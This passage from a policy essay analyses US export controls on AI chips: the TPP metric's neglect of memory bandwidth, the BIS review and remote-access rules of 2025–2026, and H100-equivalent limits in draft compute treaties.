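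The score's main advantage is that it does not depend on the workload a chip runs. To regulate measured performance, BIS would have to choose a model, batch size, prompt length and software version. NVIDIA often speeds up its chips through software updates, so a chip below the limit when it left the factory could exceed it a few months later. Manufacturers would also tune their products to do badly on the official test. The score instead uses a chip's theoretical peak performance, which a designer knows before the chip is made and a laboratory can check afterwards.

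The score is also hard to get around without hurting performance. NVIDIA could slow a finished A100's links by blowing fuses, with little effect on training. But to bring an H100-class chip down to the H20's score, it had to cut arithmetic speed by 85 percent, so training takes almost seven times as many chips. Before companies began designing for the rule, the score also ranked the generations of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs correctly, because newer chips had both faster arithmetic and faster memory. It became less reliable once NVIDIA had a reason to improve one without the other.

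This defense does not justify leaving out memory. Memory bandwidth is as easy to look up as arithmetic speed, follows as directly from the chip's design, and doesn't depend on software either.

Not every chip has a data sheet that gives the figure. CSET's *A Growing Yard*, which examines how the controls have come to affect ordinary CPUs, notes that CPU makers seldom report TOPS and asks BIS to explain how to calculate it. The paper also describes a different test for contract manufacturers, which see a customer's design but not its marketing material. They must check for HBM and for more than 50 billion transistors. CPUs rarely have HBM, so checking for it is much less useful for CPUs.

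### The rules of 2025 and 2026

BIS has responded to these weaknesses by adding other units while keeping TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world and set national quotas in TPP. A typical country's quota through 2027 would have been 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the aim was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

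The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the published regulations on 15 January 2026. Exports to China and Macau now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory, includes HBM and the graphics memory on gaming cards. The chip still needs a licence, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments from countries other than the United States.

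BIS gave two examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The limits seem to be based on the MI325X. AMD rates it at about 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is roughly 20,900, half a percent under the limit, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. As with the A100 in 2022, officials appear to have started from an existing chip's specifications and rounded, this time upward so that the chip would fall within the limits.

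Applicants under the policy must certify, among other things, that American customers will not face delays, that the buyer has security procedures, and that the chips will not go to military users. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS thus limits H200 shipments by their computing performance, although H200s differ from H100s only in memory. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that the government had announced in December 2025 that it would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee.

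BIS also no longer relies on the manufacturer's figures. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, link speed and the capacity of the memory in its package. The policy sets no limit on link speed, but BIS has now defined it, excluding traffic between dies in the same package. Under another note, any bandwidth to DRAM that does not count as link speed must count as memory bandwidth, which prevents designers from disguising memory traffic.

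The definition still has a gap because it ignores memory built into the processor. NVIDIA sells an inference system called Groq 3 LPX, whose 256 chips keep their data in such memory and read it at a combined 40 million gigabytes per second, or about 156,000 per chip. That is 24 times the 6,500 limit, but none of it counts as DRAM bandwidth. Each chip holds only half a gigabyte, so a buyer would need 64 of them just to store a 32-gigabyte model. The policy's other conditions, including that a chip was already on sale in the United States in January 2026, may well exclude this product. But a company trying to design around the limit could start with memory built into the processor.

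The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) objects that the H200 conditions are difficult to audit and enforce, and that the sales will help China build better models. A laboratory can measure a chip's bandwidth before export, but nobody in Washington can see who logs in to it afterwards.

The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers remote users and has been in force since 19 November 2026. It formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires a licence for chips going to any data center that the exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*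 (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, summed across all the data centers that an operator runs as one system. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of 32 million, so a rented cluster of that size would need a licence. A customer who stayed just below the limit could still repeat V3's main training run in about five months. A customer renting B300s would reach the limit at 214 chips if their 4-bit score counts, or at 333 if the 16-bit speed the customer uses counted instead. The control applies only to chips in 3A090 and equipment containing them. The Institute for Progress places the H20 in the lower entry, 3A991. If that is right, a foreign data center could serve Chinese customers with any number of H20s.

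BIS's summary of the November changes does not mention the January review policy. The main numerical limits in December 2026 are therefore these:

| What the limit decides | Limit |
|---|---|
| Whether a data-center chip needs a licence for China | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 |
| Whether BIS reviews the application case by case | TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |
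| How much of a product may go to China under that policy | Half the total TPP shipped to US customers |
| Whether chips for a data center with Chinese remote users need a licence | More than 12 million TPP available to those users |

The October 2022 threshold of 4,800 is still in the first row of the table. The Institute for Progress has written that the H100 and H200 exceed the current thresholds almost tenfold. That is true of the 1,600 limit, but they exceed the 4,800 limit by a factor of 3.3.

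### H100-equivalents in draft treaties

The score's omission of memory would also matter for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have the same peak 16-bit speed as 106 H20s. Those H20s could not train a model any faster than the H100s, so the unit works for a treaty meant to prevent secret training runs. But the H20s would have nearly eight times the memory bandwidth and could generate far more text. If inspectors also worried about a hidden group running many copies of an existing model, or using one to produce training data, they would need a second limit, on memory bandwidth. A limit equal to the bandwidth of 16 H100s would be 53,600 gigabytes per second, enough to allow at most 13 H20s.
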